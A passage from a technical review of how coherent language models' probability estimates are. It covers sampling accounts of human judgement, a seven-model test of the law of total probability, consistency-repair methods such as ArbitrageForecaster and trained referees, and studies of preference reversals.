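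The same study tested Qwen3.8-27B with thinking switched off. Probabilities taken from the model's first token added up to only 0.71 across the three labels, which shrinkage towards one half cannot explain. With this method, the total for a statement and its negation was much too low, but it was slightly too high when the model wrote its probabilities out. Some of the incoherence therefore depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. Jev's incoherence is also clearly persistent, since its errors on negations were about five times what noise would cause and averaging two runs barely changed them.

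### When thinking has a price

If each sample takes time or money, the best number of samples may be small. Resource-rational analysis, an approach associated with Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, evaluates a reasoner by how well it uses limited time and effort. Ku and colleagues recommend using it to infer from a language model's errors what procedure the model might be using.

"One and Done?" (Vul et al., 2014) applies this idea to sampling and finds that someone with many decisions to make may do best with very few samples for each. Suppose one of two options is right with probability 0.7. Guessing at random is right half the time, choosing the option favoured by a single sample is right 58% of the time, and following the majority of three samples is right 61% of the time. Unlimited sampling raises this only to 70%, so it is often better to decide quickly and move on to the next decision.

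For probability estimates, suppose that p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and that b = 1. The average squared error is then 1/(6(N + 2)). If a sample is worth taking only when it reduces this error by at least 0.001, the reasoner should stop after 11 samples, when the check on "A or B" still averages 0.077. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the threshold falls to 0.0001, the best number of samples rises to 39, and the check falls to 0.024. A reasoner can therefore be incoherent even when it takes the right number of samples, and cheaper computation should make it more coherent, though less than proportionally.

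A reasoner with a small sample can still be coherent on average. Zhu and his co-authors describe an alternative that adds the extra cases to the four combinations of A and B instead of to each question separately. "A" then receives two shares of the extra cases, "B and not A" one share, and "A or B" three. Since 2 + 1 = 3, the check averages zero for any N. People's answers don't follow this rule, perhaps because it requires them to work out how each question divides into combinations. A reasoner could therefore become more coherent by relating its questions to each other, without drawing more samples.

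Qian and He, in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, apply a similar idea of bounded rationality to language models. They define rational reasoning under a limited budget as giving the best of K sampled answers, as judged by a scoring program. A model's irrationality is the gap between the value of that best answer and the average value of its answers. On a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 produced at least one correct answer for 85% of problems, but its answers were correct only 49% of the time on average.

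If each attempt has probability p of being good, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.2, this probability falls from 80% with one attempt to 41% with four and 3% with sixteen. If p = 0, it stays at 100% regardless of the number of attempts. Voting among several of the scorer's judgements makes the verdict less noisy but doesn't remove any bias in the scorer.

Under this definition, a model can look less rational without any change in its behaviour, because increasing K can only raise the value of the best candidate. A weak model can also score well. On the same mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of only 0.11 because even its best candidates were right just 12% of the time. And since the definition scores each answer separately, it would not detect two highly rated opinions that contradict each other.

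### Why one long chain differs from many samples

*Noise in Cognition* explains that, in the sampling theory of human judgement, the number of samples determines how long a person takes to respond. Reasoning tokens can't simply be counted as samples in the formula for the Bayesian sampler, because the formula assumes independent samples and each step in a chain of reasoning depends on the steps before it.

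In the model of human judgment in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023), each case that comes to mind tends to resemble the previous one, so it adds less information than an independent case would. If successive cases have a correlation of 0.9, for example, 100 of them provide about as much information as 5 independent ones. The starting point also affects the estimate. People give a higher probability to "baby bottles and other bottles made of glass" than to "bottles made of glass", although the two descriptions cover the same things. An unusual first example can lower the estimate instead.

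After enough steps, the output of the kind of sampler in that model no longer depends on where it started. This isn't guaranteed for a language model, because the opening lines of its reasoning stay in the context. If those lines give reasons to expect rain, a longer chain of thought may just add more such reasons.

Asking for several estimates in one answer doesn't solve this. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a truck for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, the model gave 2%. Asked for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. These look more like numbers placed around one guess than five separate judgments. In a larger experiment, asking for weights as well as candidate estimates raised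 the average error by two to four percentage points on three measures.

Dependence between steps can also be an advantage. In Jhang's tests, a short step-by-step calculation brought the error close to zero on problems with a known answer. A chain can build on a correct intermediate result that a fresh attempt would have to find again. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves a simple version of this. If a problem has two independent steps, each with a 20% chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten separate runs gets both right is 34%. If correct steps from different runs can be combined, the chance rises to 80%. The larger figure assumes there is a way to recognize a correct step, which is easier in arithmetic than in forecasting.

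The 2023 model could also explain why harder questions lead to longer thinking. It assumes that people choosing between two options stop sampling once one option leads by a set number of samples. If the required lead is two and the samples are independent, an evenly balanced question takes four samples on average, while a question where 90% of samples favour one side takes about 2.4. Longer thinking is then associated with less reliable choices, even though the extra samples don't make the choices less reliable.

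### What a biased sampler leaves uncorrected

More samples bring an estimate closer to the average of whatever the reasoner is sampling. In a classic experiment that Zhu, Sanborn and Chater discuss, people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel ended in "ing", and how many had "n" as their sixth letter. They gave a higher number for "ing" because those words come to mind more easily, even though every one of them also has "n" as its sixth letter. Recalling more words in the same way would make a person more confident in the same mistake.

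The wording of a question can bias which cases a reasoner samples, and so bias its probability estimates. If "will it rain?" brings too many rainy days to mind and "will it stay dry?" too many dry ones, the two estimates will add up to more than 1 however many independent samples the reasoner draws. One remedy is to draw the cases in a way that doesn't depend on the wording.

Separate runs of a language model may share a bias of this kind. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared eight reasoning models with people on 210 everyday inferences. The models failed to reproduce the spread of human answers, and their reasoning showed signs of a common pattern. If a model approaches a question the same way each time, every run will repeat any error in that approach. Potash found persistent incoherence that was specific to certain items and unrelated to reasoning length.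 This looks more like the result of biased sampling than of too few samples.

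## Probabilities that should agree: a test of seven models

A model can pass the simplest coherence check, that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, and still contradict itself when a question takes several steps. The law of total probability gives a harder check. If exactly one of several hidden causes z₁, z₂, … is present, the probability of an event X must equal a weighted sum:

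P(X) = P(z₁) × P(X given z₁) + P(z₂) × P(X given z₂) + …

Potash tested whether seven recent models obey this law when they have to infer the hidden cause from records in the prompt. One motive was Scientist AI, a proposal from the organization LawZero for a system that predicts without pursuing goals. It could answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and if the two methods disagreed, its answer would depend on which one it used.

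### One item in numbers

One of the test items concerns a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. The prompt gives these facts:

- Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time.
- A careful source is right 85% of the time and a careless one 55% of the time, and 65% of sources are careful.
- A source with a perfect record over five reports predicts that the plant will close.
- A source with no record predicts that it will stay open, as does the Vigoum Gazette, which has a poor record.

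The hidden cause is whether the Gazette is careful. Given its record, the correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. If it is careful, its report deserves more weight, and the probability of closure is 0.114. If it is careless, the probability of closure is 0.374. The weighted sum is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which is also the correct direct answer.

Potash asks the model for five probabilities, each in a separate session. Suppose a model answers 0.40 for closure, 0.30 for the Gazette being careful, 0.70 for it being careless, 0.10 for closure if the Gazette is careful, and 0.40 for closure if it is careless. The weighted sum is 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.31, nine percentage points below its direct answer of 0.40.

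The study measures this gap in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The residual is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the weighted sum, which here is −0.41 − (−0.80) = 0.39. On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as a move from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

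A model could pass this item without reading the records by answering 0.5 to all five questions. Its weighted sum would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as its direct answer. The same approach would fail on an item with three hidden causes, where the sum would be 0.75. Each item's correct answer follows from the numbers used to generate it, so Potash could measure accuracy separately.

### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

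A single large residual may be a fluke, so Potash asked 60 of the items in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that…" and "How likely is it that…". For example, models A and B might both have a residual of 0.5 in the first wording. Across all three, A might have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, while B has 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. The averages are 0.4 for A and zero for B, so A's conflict persists across wordings and B's is noise.

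Averaging three wordings doesn't remove all the noise. If the residuals for one item vary with variance σ², their average still has variance σ²/3. Squaring the averages turns this leftover noise into apparent incoherence, even for a perfectly coherent model. The study therefore subtracts it:

persistent incoherence = √(average of squared mean residuals − σ²/3)

For model A, σ² is 0.01 and the result is √(0.16 − 0.003), or about 0.40. For model B, σ² is 0.21, so the amount under the root is negative and the study would count it as zero. In practice, both terms under the root are averages over 83 comparisons, because an estimate from one item would be very rough.

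The correction makes a large difference for unstable models. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had rewording noise of 0.53. Without the correction, its persistent incoherence would have been about 0.33 instead of 0.11.

The three wordings are very similar, however, and the study used each one only once. Its noise term therefore combines sensitivity to wording with randomness between runs. An error that appears in all three wordings might still disappear if someone described the plant's situation differently.

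### How the models compared

The items came in four families. The first, which included the textile plant, involved sources of uncertain reliability. The second was about which of three faults a pump had, and the third about what would happen if a laboratory charged a battery in a particular way. The fourth and hardest came from HoVer, a collection of claims that each depend on several linked facts. Potash replaced the names in these claims with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory. Every family except the batteries came in two versions, one that stated every probability and one that used words such as "usually".

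All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, which covered 95 items. Ninety items tested the law of total probability over a hidden cause, and five tested the battery calculation. The table shows the results for the 90 items. The estimates of persistent incoherence use only those asked in three wordings.

| Model (effort setting) | Reasoning tokens per answer | Mean size of residual | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Rewording noise |
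|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (medium) | 400 | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) | 500 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (high) | 16,900 | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 (low) | 7,200 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | 4,400 | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 (high) | 6,700 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 |
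| Claude Haiku 5.5 (medium) | 1,100 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its weighted sums by 1.5 percentage points on average, Opus's by 1.9, and Haiku's by 6.1. The gaps between the top two models and the bottom three are statistically clear, but the order within each group is not. Haiku is the only model that DeepSeek reliably outperformed.

The decomposition distinguishes Gemini from GLM, which have the same mean residual and similar noise. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero, while many of Gemini's stay on one side of zero, so averaging several answers should make GLM much more coherent but leave most of Gemini's persistent conflict in place. DeepSeek has almost no error on most items and large, stable errors on a few. Its persistent incoherence is higher than its mean residual because persistent incoherence is a root mean square, which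 gives large errors extra weight.

The persistent errors have no common pattern that a single adjustment could correct. On the HoVer items with verbal evidence, Gemini's direct answers were on average 0.32 lower than its weighted sums, while DeepSeek's were 0.19 higher. For most models, the average signed error was much smaller than the variation between items.

All the models did well on short calculations with every number given, and no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055 on the pump and source items of this kind. They did worse with verbal evidence, but the difference was smaller on simple problems. On the verbal pump items, which have only one hidden fault, six of the seven models had residuals of 0.11 or less. On the verbal HoVer items, the residuals ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Haiku.

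Models sometimes gave incompatible answers about long chains of linked facts even when all the numbers were stated. On those HoVer items, the mean residual was 0.38 for Haiku, 0.19 for DeepSeek and 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The models had everything they needed to compute compatible answers, so these failures can't come from reading words like "usually" differently in different sessions.

One item about batteries shows how such a failure can happen. The question was how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if a technician charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the share of slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity (132 out of 196). That share is too high because technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from the older line, which kept their capacity more often. In separate sessions, DeepSeek gave the correct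 share of batteries from each line and the correct success rate for each. Those answers combine to 0.605, the right answer, so DeepSeek could do every part of the calculation but answered a different question in the direct session.

### Large residuals as a warning of error

Within every model, direct answers tended to be less accurate when the residual was larger, with rank correlations between residual and error of 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. The lowest ratio, for GPT-6.1 Sol, is based on only two residuals above 0.5.

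A researcher can therefore use residuals to flag unreliable answers without knowing the correct ones, though part of the link between residuals and errors is arithmetic. If the direct answer and the weighted sum are 0.8 apart, at least one of them is off by 0.4 or more. The residual is the direct answer's error minus the weighted sum's error, so a larger error in the direct answer tends to produce a larger residual. If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the size of the direct answer's error would be about 0.37. The observed correlations are higher, but this arithmetic is enough to explain much of their size.

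A large residual also doesn't show which answer to discard. When Gemini's residual was above 0.5, its weighted sum was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time. For Haiku, this was true only 28% of the time, so replacing its direct answers with weighted sums would usually have made them worse. Across all items, every model's weighted sum was the better answer less than half the time.

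### Longer reasoning and coherence

The two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning. Grok, GLM and Gemini wrote roughly ten times as much and were less coherent. DeepSeek wrote about 40 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and came third. But Haiku also wrote fairly little and was the least coherent. These models come from six companies and differ in size and training, so the comparison is weak evidence about what reasoning does. A strong model may need fewer steps to reach a good answer.

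Potash also examined how residuals varied with reasoning length within each model. Across items, GPT-6.1 Sol's residuals tended to be smaller when it reasoned longer (a correlation of −0.22), while Haiku's tended to be larger (+0.25). Differences in difficulty between items could explain Haiku's result. Comparing three wordings of the same item removes those differences, and the correlations in that comparison were between −0.08 and +0.13, none of which could be distinguished from zero.

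This is the study's best evidence on length, but it doesn't rule out a modest relationship in either direction, because the intervals for individual models extend as far as −0.23 and +0.28.

Each residual also depends on at least five sessions. If more thought corrects the direct answer but the other answers still share a mistake, the residual will grow even though the model has become more accurate.

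Most importantly, each model ran at a single effort setting, so the study doesn't show how raising a model's effort would affect its coherence. Potash did confirm that the companies' settings change the number of reasoning tokens. Measuring coherence at different settings would be cheap for some models, since the whole run cost about $4 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Audits that change the reasoning setting

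Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing experiment in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, where they applied the law of total probability to four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked models for the probability of a condition with one fact about the patient withheld, the probability of each possible value of that fact, and the probability of the condition given each value. The models included GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort.

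The language models' answers were usually much less consistent than those of a statistical model trained on the correct probabilities. No language model did best on all four tasks, so high effort did not give GPT-5 a dependable advantage. The comparison of GPT-5 at two effort settings covers only one model, but it is more direct evidence than a comparison between different companies' models.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also found a large benefit from reasoning, on a different kind of consistency. It tested three open models playing 20 Questions, with reasoning switched off and on. As the answers came in, each model judged how well each candidate animal fitted all the answers so far. The study compared these judgements with what Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, implied from the model's own probabilities for the individual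 answers. Reasoning brought the two much closer for all three models, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

The size of this improvement is uncertain because the method of obtaining probabilities may also have changed. Filbry and his co-authors used token probabilities for non-reasoning models and written probabilities for reasoning models. The method alone can change how coherent a model looks, as Li and colleagues found with Qwen3.8-27B.

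Reasoning also helped with explicit calculations. In one example, a laboratory measurement made it 96.7% likely that a sample was a particular fictional protein. Gemma-4-31B gave 64.3% without reasoning and 96.7% with it. This fits Potash's data, where models that reason had almost no trouble with short calculations.

The benefit did not extend to related questions in separate sessions. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events and checked three rules: the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, a stricter condition should not be more likely than a looser one, and equivalent wordings should get the same probability. For almost every model and rule, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation, even for models that reasoned. Gemma gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would fall below $140 at some point in 2026, but only a 70% chance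 that it would fall below $150.

These rates probably exaggerate the problem, because the audit counted any difference, however small, as a violation and took only one answer per question, so noise alone could produce one. When the researchers asked the related questions in a single conversation, Gemma's violations fell to one scenario in 30. Having its earlier answers in view helped the model more than thinking longer about each question.

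*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found much the same with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and largely ruled out noise as the cause of the incoherence. The model answered 95% of questions about share prices identically in all five runs, so averaging the runs improved coherence only slightly. Asking all 14 related questions together removed nearly all the incoherence.

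Even when reasoning helps across separate questions, it may help with only one rule. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) added the instruction "Let's think step by step" to prompts for Llama-3-8B, a small older model from Meta. They measured its confidence in an answer by how often it gave that answer in 16 attempts. On a two-step question, its confidence in the answer should equal its confidence in the first step times its confidence in the second step given the first. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average deviation from this rule from 0.244 to 0.144. But rewording a question changed the model's confidence almost as much with step-by-step reasoning as without it, by an average of 0.488 compared with 0.498.

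## Searching for consistent forecasts

GPT-OSS-120B became almost fully coherent when Andrews and Sarkar asked it all the related questions at once. A program can build on this by finding questions related to the user's, collecting forecasts for those too, and adjusting the answers until they are consistent. This uses the extra computation to make the forecasts coherent rather than to reason longer about a single question.

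Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built such a program in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). The models they used are long out of date, but their design is still useful because it tests whether repairing one kind of inconsistency helps with others.

### Ten checks and a common unit

The study uses ten rules that a set of forecasts should obey.

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
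| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| And | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is no less than P(A) or P(B), and no more than P(A) + P(B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
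| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + (1 − P(B)) × P(A given not B) |

The last rule is the law of total probability, which Potash later tested on seven models. Paleka and his co-authors took questions from prediction websites and news articles and had GPT-4o combine them into sets that fitted each rule. They then asked the forecasting model each question separately.

The arbitrage measure compares violations of different rules by treating the forecasts as prices in a market run by an automatic dealer. A trader who moves the price of a question from q to p earns log p − log q if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it doesn't. The measure is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by moving the prices. This profit is finite because the dealer's prices move with each trade.

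Suppose a model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The trader moves these prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, which earns about $0.01 whether or not the event happens. For forecasts a and b of an event and its negation, the measure is

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

V is about 0.0001 for 0.5 and 0.51. It is about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, although their sum differs from 1 by 0.1, the same amount as for 0.5 and 0.6. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small difference in probability can mean a large difference in odds. The study counts any value of 0.01 or more as a violation.

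More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, though this depended on the check. On questions from prediction websites, violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 or 0). On news questions, the correlation for the negation rule was −0.36, so models that broke it more tended to be slightly more accurate. FutureSearch, which studies forecasting agents, also found that more consistent agents were more accurate. Consistency is probably a useful sign of a good forecaster, but making a forecaster more consistent won't necessarily make it better.

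### What a chain of thought added

Paleka and his co-authors ran six models with and without a written chain of thought, but they draw no conclusion about how the reasoning affected consistency. In their tests on news questions, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini broke the negation rule in 52% of cases, compared with 43% for its conversational model GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning model broke the conditional rule less often (66% against 88%), but its average violation across all ten checks was about twice as large. The models differ in more than reasoning, so this doesn't show that reasoning made o1-mini less consistent, but a model trained to reason still contradicted itself on about half of the simplest questions.

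One possible explanation is that the reasoning often comes too late to change the forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that models' forecasts were largely fixed before they began to reason. A single pass with no reasoning recovered the answer and confidence the model would later give. If a model starts with incompatible answers to two related questions, it may justify both when it reasons about each separately.

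### ArbitrageForecaster

The program that Paleka and his co-authors built, ArbitrageForecaster, handles a question in four steps:

1. It generates related questions, such as the negation or a paraphrase.
2. It asks the underlying model for a forecast on each one.
3. It replaces the forecasts with the consistent set that gives the trader the largest guaranteed profit. For 0.5 and 0.6, these are the 0.45 and 0.55 from the example above.
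4. It returns the new forecast for the original question.

One round doesn't guarantee consistency, because the program uses different related questions for each question it is asked. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program combines 0.5 and 0.6 to get about 0.55 for the original question, and 0.6 and 0.7 to get about 0.65 for the first paraphrase. The two answers are still 0.1 apart.

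The remedy is to repeat the procedure, using the repaired forecaster as the underlying model for the next round. For checks that always generate the related question in the same way, the paper proves that the violation shrinks to zero if the forecasts settle at values strictly between 0 and 1. It gives no general guarantee that they will settle.

Repetition is also expensive. Applying all ten checks once takes 49 model calls per question, and each further level multiplies that number by 49. With GPT-4o-mini, one level would cost about $0.02 per question, and four would cost about $2,500. Paleka and his co-authors therefore tried only the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. They repeated the first two to a depth of four, and applied expected evidence up to four times in a row, with a new related question each time.

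The table shows the average violations on news questions after the fourth round. Lower is better in every column.

| Repaired check | Negation | Paraphrase | And | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
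| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The program became much more consistent on the checks it repaired, but this didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. Repairing negation cut violations of the negation rule by almost 90%, but doubled violations of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate.

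As in the earlier rain example, repairing one rule can break another. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to A, 0.4 to B given A, and 0.2 to "A and B". These forecasts satisfy the conditional rule, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But the model gives only 0.6 to "not both A and B", so the negation repair raises "A and B" from 0.2 to about 0.29. If the other two forecasts are already consistent with their negations, the repair leaves them unchanged, and the three forecasts no longer satisfy the conditional rule.

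This loss of accuracy is possible because the program returns only one of the forecasts. The repair improves their combined logarithmic score by an amount equal to the trader's guaranteed profit, but if the model is worse at forecasting negated questions, the repair also brings some of that error into the answer the user sees.

The expected-evidence check is an exception to the general result. Adjusting forecasts to better satisfy it reduced the average violation on all ten checks and improved the Brier score. The authors had predicted this because each round of adjustment makes the forecaster consider a new, relevant event. They don't consider the evidence clear, and the adjustment also combines several noisy forecasts, which could improve accuracy without any gain in coherence. A fair test would compare this method with a model that thinks about the same related events in a chain of thought,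 but the authors leave that test to future work.

### An older line of search

Methods for repairing a model's beliefs as a group predate these forecasting experiments. Andrews and Sarkar cite BeliefBank (2021), which gave a language model a memory of its earlier statements. In maieutic prompting (2022), a model explains why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then explains those explanations. REFLEX (2023) builds a similar graph of beliefs beneath each candidate answer. Both methods then use a logic solver to choose the true-or-false labels that best fit the model's confidence and the links between statements.

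Although these systems work on yes-or-no beliefs and ArbitrageForecaster works on probabilities, both can only weigh the beliefs and links that the model supplies. If the model is confident in a false statement and generates plausible support for it, the most consistent set of beliefs may include that statement.

### Newer models and a trained referee

Newer models' results on simple consistency checks depend on whether related questions are asked together or in separate sessions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) examined the probabilities that models gave to the possible outcomes of an event. Most models did very well on two checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other. Staying consistent across separate sessions is harder, and Andrews and Sarkar found incoherence in all 15 models they tested this way. The least coherent model's guaranteed loss was about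 100 times that of the most coherent, while their Brier scores differed much less.

A model's coherence also depends on what it considers alongside a question. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar put each event and its complement in the same prompt, but less coherent when they paired less closely related events. Telling the model to count past share returns in each range and then apply its judgement made it much less coherent, although giving it the finished counts helped. Extra steps can evidently introduce new disagreements if the model carries them out differently in each session.

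*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to ArbitrageForecaster. Claude Opus 4.7 writes each question's negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of stricter and looser versions. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, forecasts each one and gives its reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads all the forecasts with their reasons and revises each forecast.

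Yuan and her co-authors trained the smaller model for this job, and it revises the forecasts with its thinking mode off, so most of the extra computation is GPT-5.1's work on related questions. The table uses 1,587 questions to compare the method with less compute-intensive ways of using or repairing the forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements over GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

| Method | Brier score | Violations of rules about sums | Violations of the ordering rule |
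|---|---|---|---|
| Trained referee | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained referee | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

It is easy to make forecasts perfectly consistent with these rules, but one way of doing so makes them less accurate. The difficulty is deciding which forecast to change. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the right numbers were 40% and 30%, the change makes a correct first forecast wrong.

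The referee does better when it sees the reasons behind the forecasts. When Yuan and her co-authors removed the reasons, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The method also improved forecasts for negated questions by about 20%, twice as much as for the originals. This suggests that GPT-5.1 was worse at negated questions to begin with, which would also explain why ArbitrageForecaster became less accurate when it made the forecasts for questions and their negations consistent.

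These results are much better than those of 2024, but they don't fully answer the earlier objection. The consistency scores cover the same three kinds of rule the referee was trained on, so they don't show whether its forecasts would also satisfy the conditional rule. The referee also learned from the outcomes of past questions, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from better forecasting rather than from resolving contradictions.

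### When a model judges its own answers

A model that resolves disagreements between its own answers may favour whichever it reached last. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, took one answer from Qwen3-8B partway through its reasoning and another at the end. When the two differed, they asked the same model to choose between them, presenting the answers without labels and in balanced order. It chose the later answer 97.7% of the time on reasoning problems set in stories and 95.1% on a broad test of knowledge.

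The later answer was often wrong. When only the earlier answer was right, the model never chose it in the story problems and chose it in 6.7% of the knowledge questions. Across the story problems where exactly one answer was right, the model chose correctly 44.1% of the time, slightly worse than chance. It assigned its wrong choices a probability of nearly 100%.

Shen and Yao interpret this as a preference for answers that follow longer reasoning. Since the labels were hidden, the model may instead have reasoned its way back to the conclusion it had just reached. Either way, its verdict added little new evidence. Asking three other models to solve the disputed questions worked better, raising average accuracy across seven benchmarks by 2.45 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, compared with keeping its final answer.

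This result comes from a small model choosing between answers to one question, so it may not apply to a stronger model comparing forecasts for several questions. But it points to a danger in any method that seeks consistency by having a model revise its own answers, because the model can remove a disagreement by discarding the correct answer.

### Building coherence in by training

Searching for consistency takes extra computation for every question, while training takes a lot once and little afterwards. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) compares the two approaches in small models that take an image and output a probability for each option in a list. These models write no reasoning, so the paper compares training with extra queries, not with longer reasoning.

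In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.98 that a guitar was to the upper left of a dog. When the researchers merged that option with "bottom right", the model gave the combined option only 0.31. A coherent model would have given it at least 0.98.

The study measures such failures by adding the original probabilities within each merged group and comparing the totals with the model's new answers. The violation is half the sum of the absolute differences. It averaged 14.8 percentage points for the smallest model. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option reduced this to 11.6 points but required one query per option, and the questions had three to six options.

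Training worked better. Noh and his co-authors showed the model each training question with its options reordered, merged, removed or added. They calculated the target response to every version from one set of probabilities, a weighted average of the model's original answer (70%) and the true label (30%). If the targets for A and B were 0.5 and 0.2, the target for "A or B" was 0.7. The training reduced the violation to 5.8 points and raised accuracy from 60.8% to 67.1%. It took 42 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The improvement also held when merged options were worded in ways the model hadn't seen in training.

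Ordinary training on the correct answers raised accuracy almost as much, to 66.6%, but increased the violation to 19.3 points. The model became more confident about each question separately, without learning how the questions were related. But Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes reduced violations on the benchmark of Paleka and his co-authors, although the training didn't reward consistency.

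Andrews proposes applying the same approach to choices. Developers would generate artificial choice problems and collect a model's answers. They would then penalize the model according to how far its answers are from fitting any single set of preferences, so they wouldn't need to decide which answers are correct.

Suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 pears. When the prices are reversed, it buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so its choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other. One of Andrews's penalties measures how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradiction, which is 20% here. Another test checks whether choices under uncertainty fit a single combination of probabilities and preferences.

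Andrews has not yet trained a model this way, and some existing tests may be too easy for training. In a 2023 study he cites, GPT-3.5 already scored above 0.997 out of 1 on budget problems with two goods. Larger sets of choices would probably expose more contradictions.

A model penalized only for incoherence can easily avoid the penalty without forecasting well. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. Both successful training methods guard against this by rewarding accuracy as well as consistency, and by keeping the new answers close to the original ones.

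## Choices between gambles at low and high reasoning settings

Researchers can check a forecast against what happens, but no outcome shows whether someone should prefer a likely small win to an unlikely large one. They can only test whether the person's answers are consistent. The best-known inconsistency is the preference reversal in the opening example, where a model chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other.

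### How people reverse their preferences

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value (the average payoff over many plays). In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

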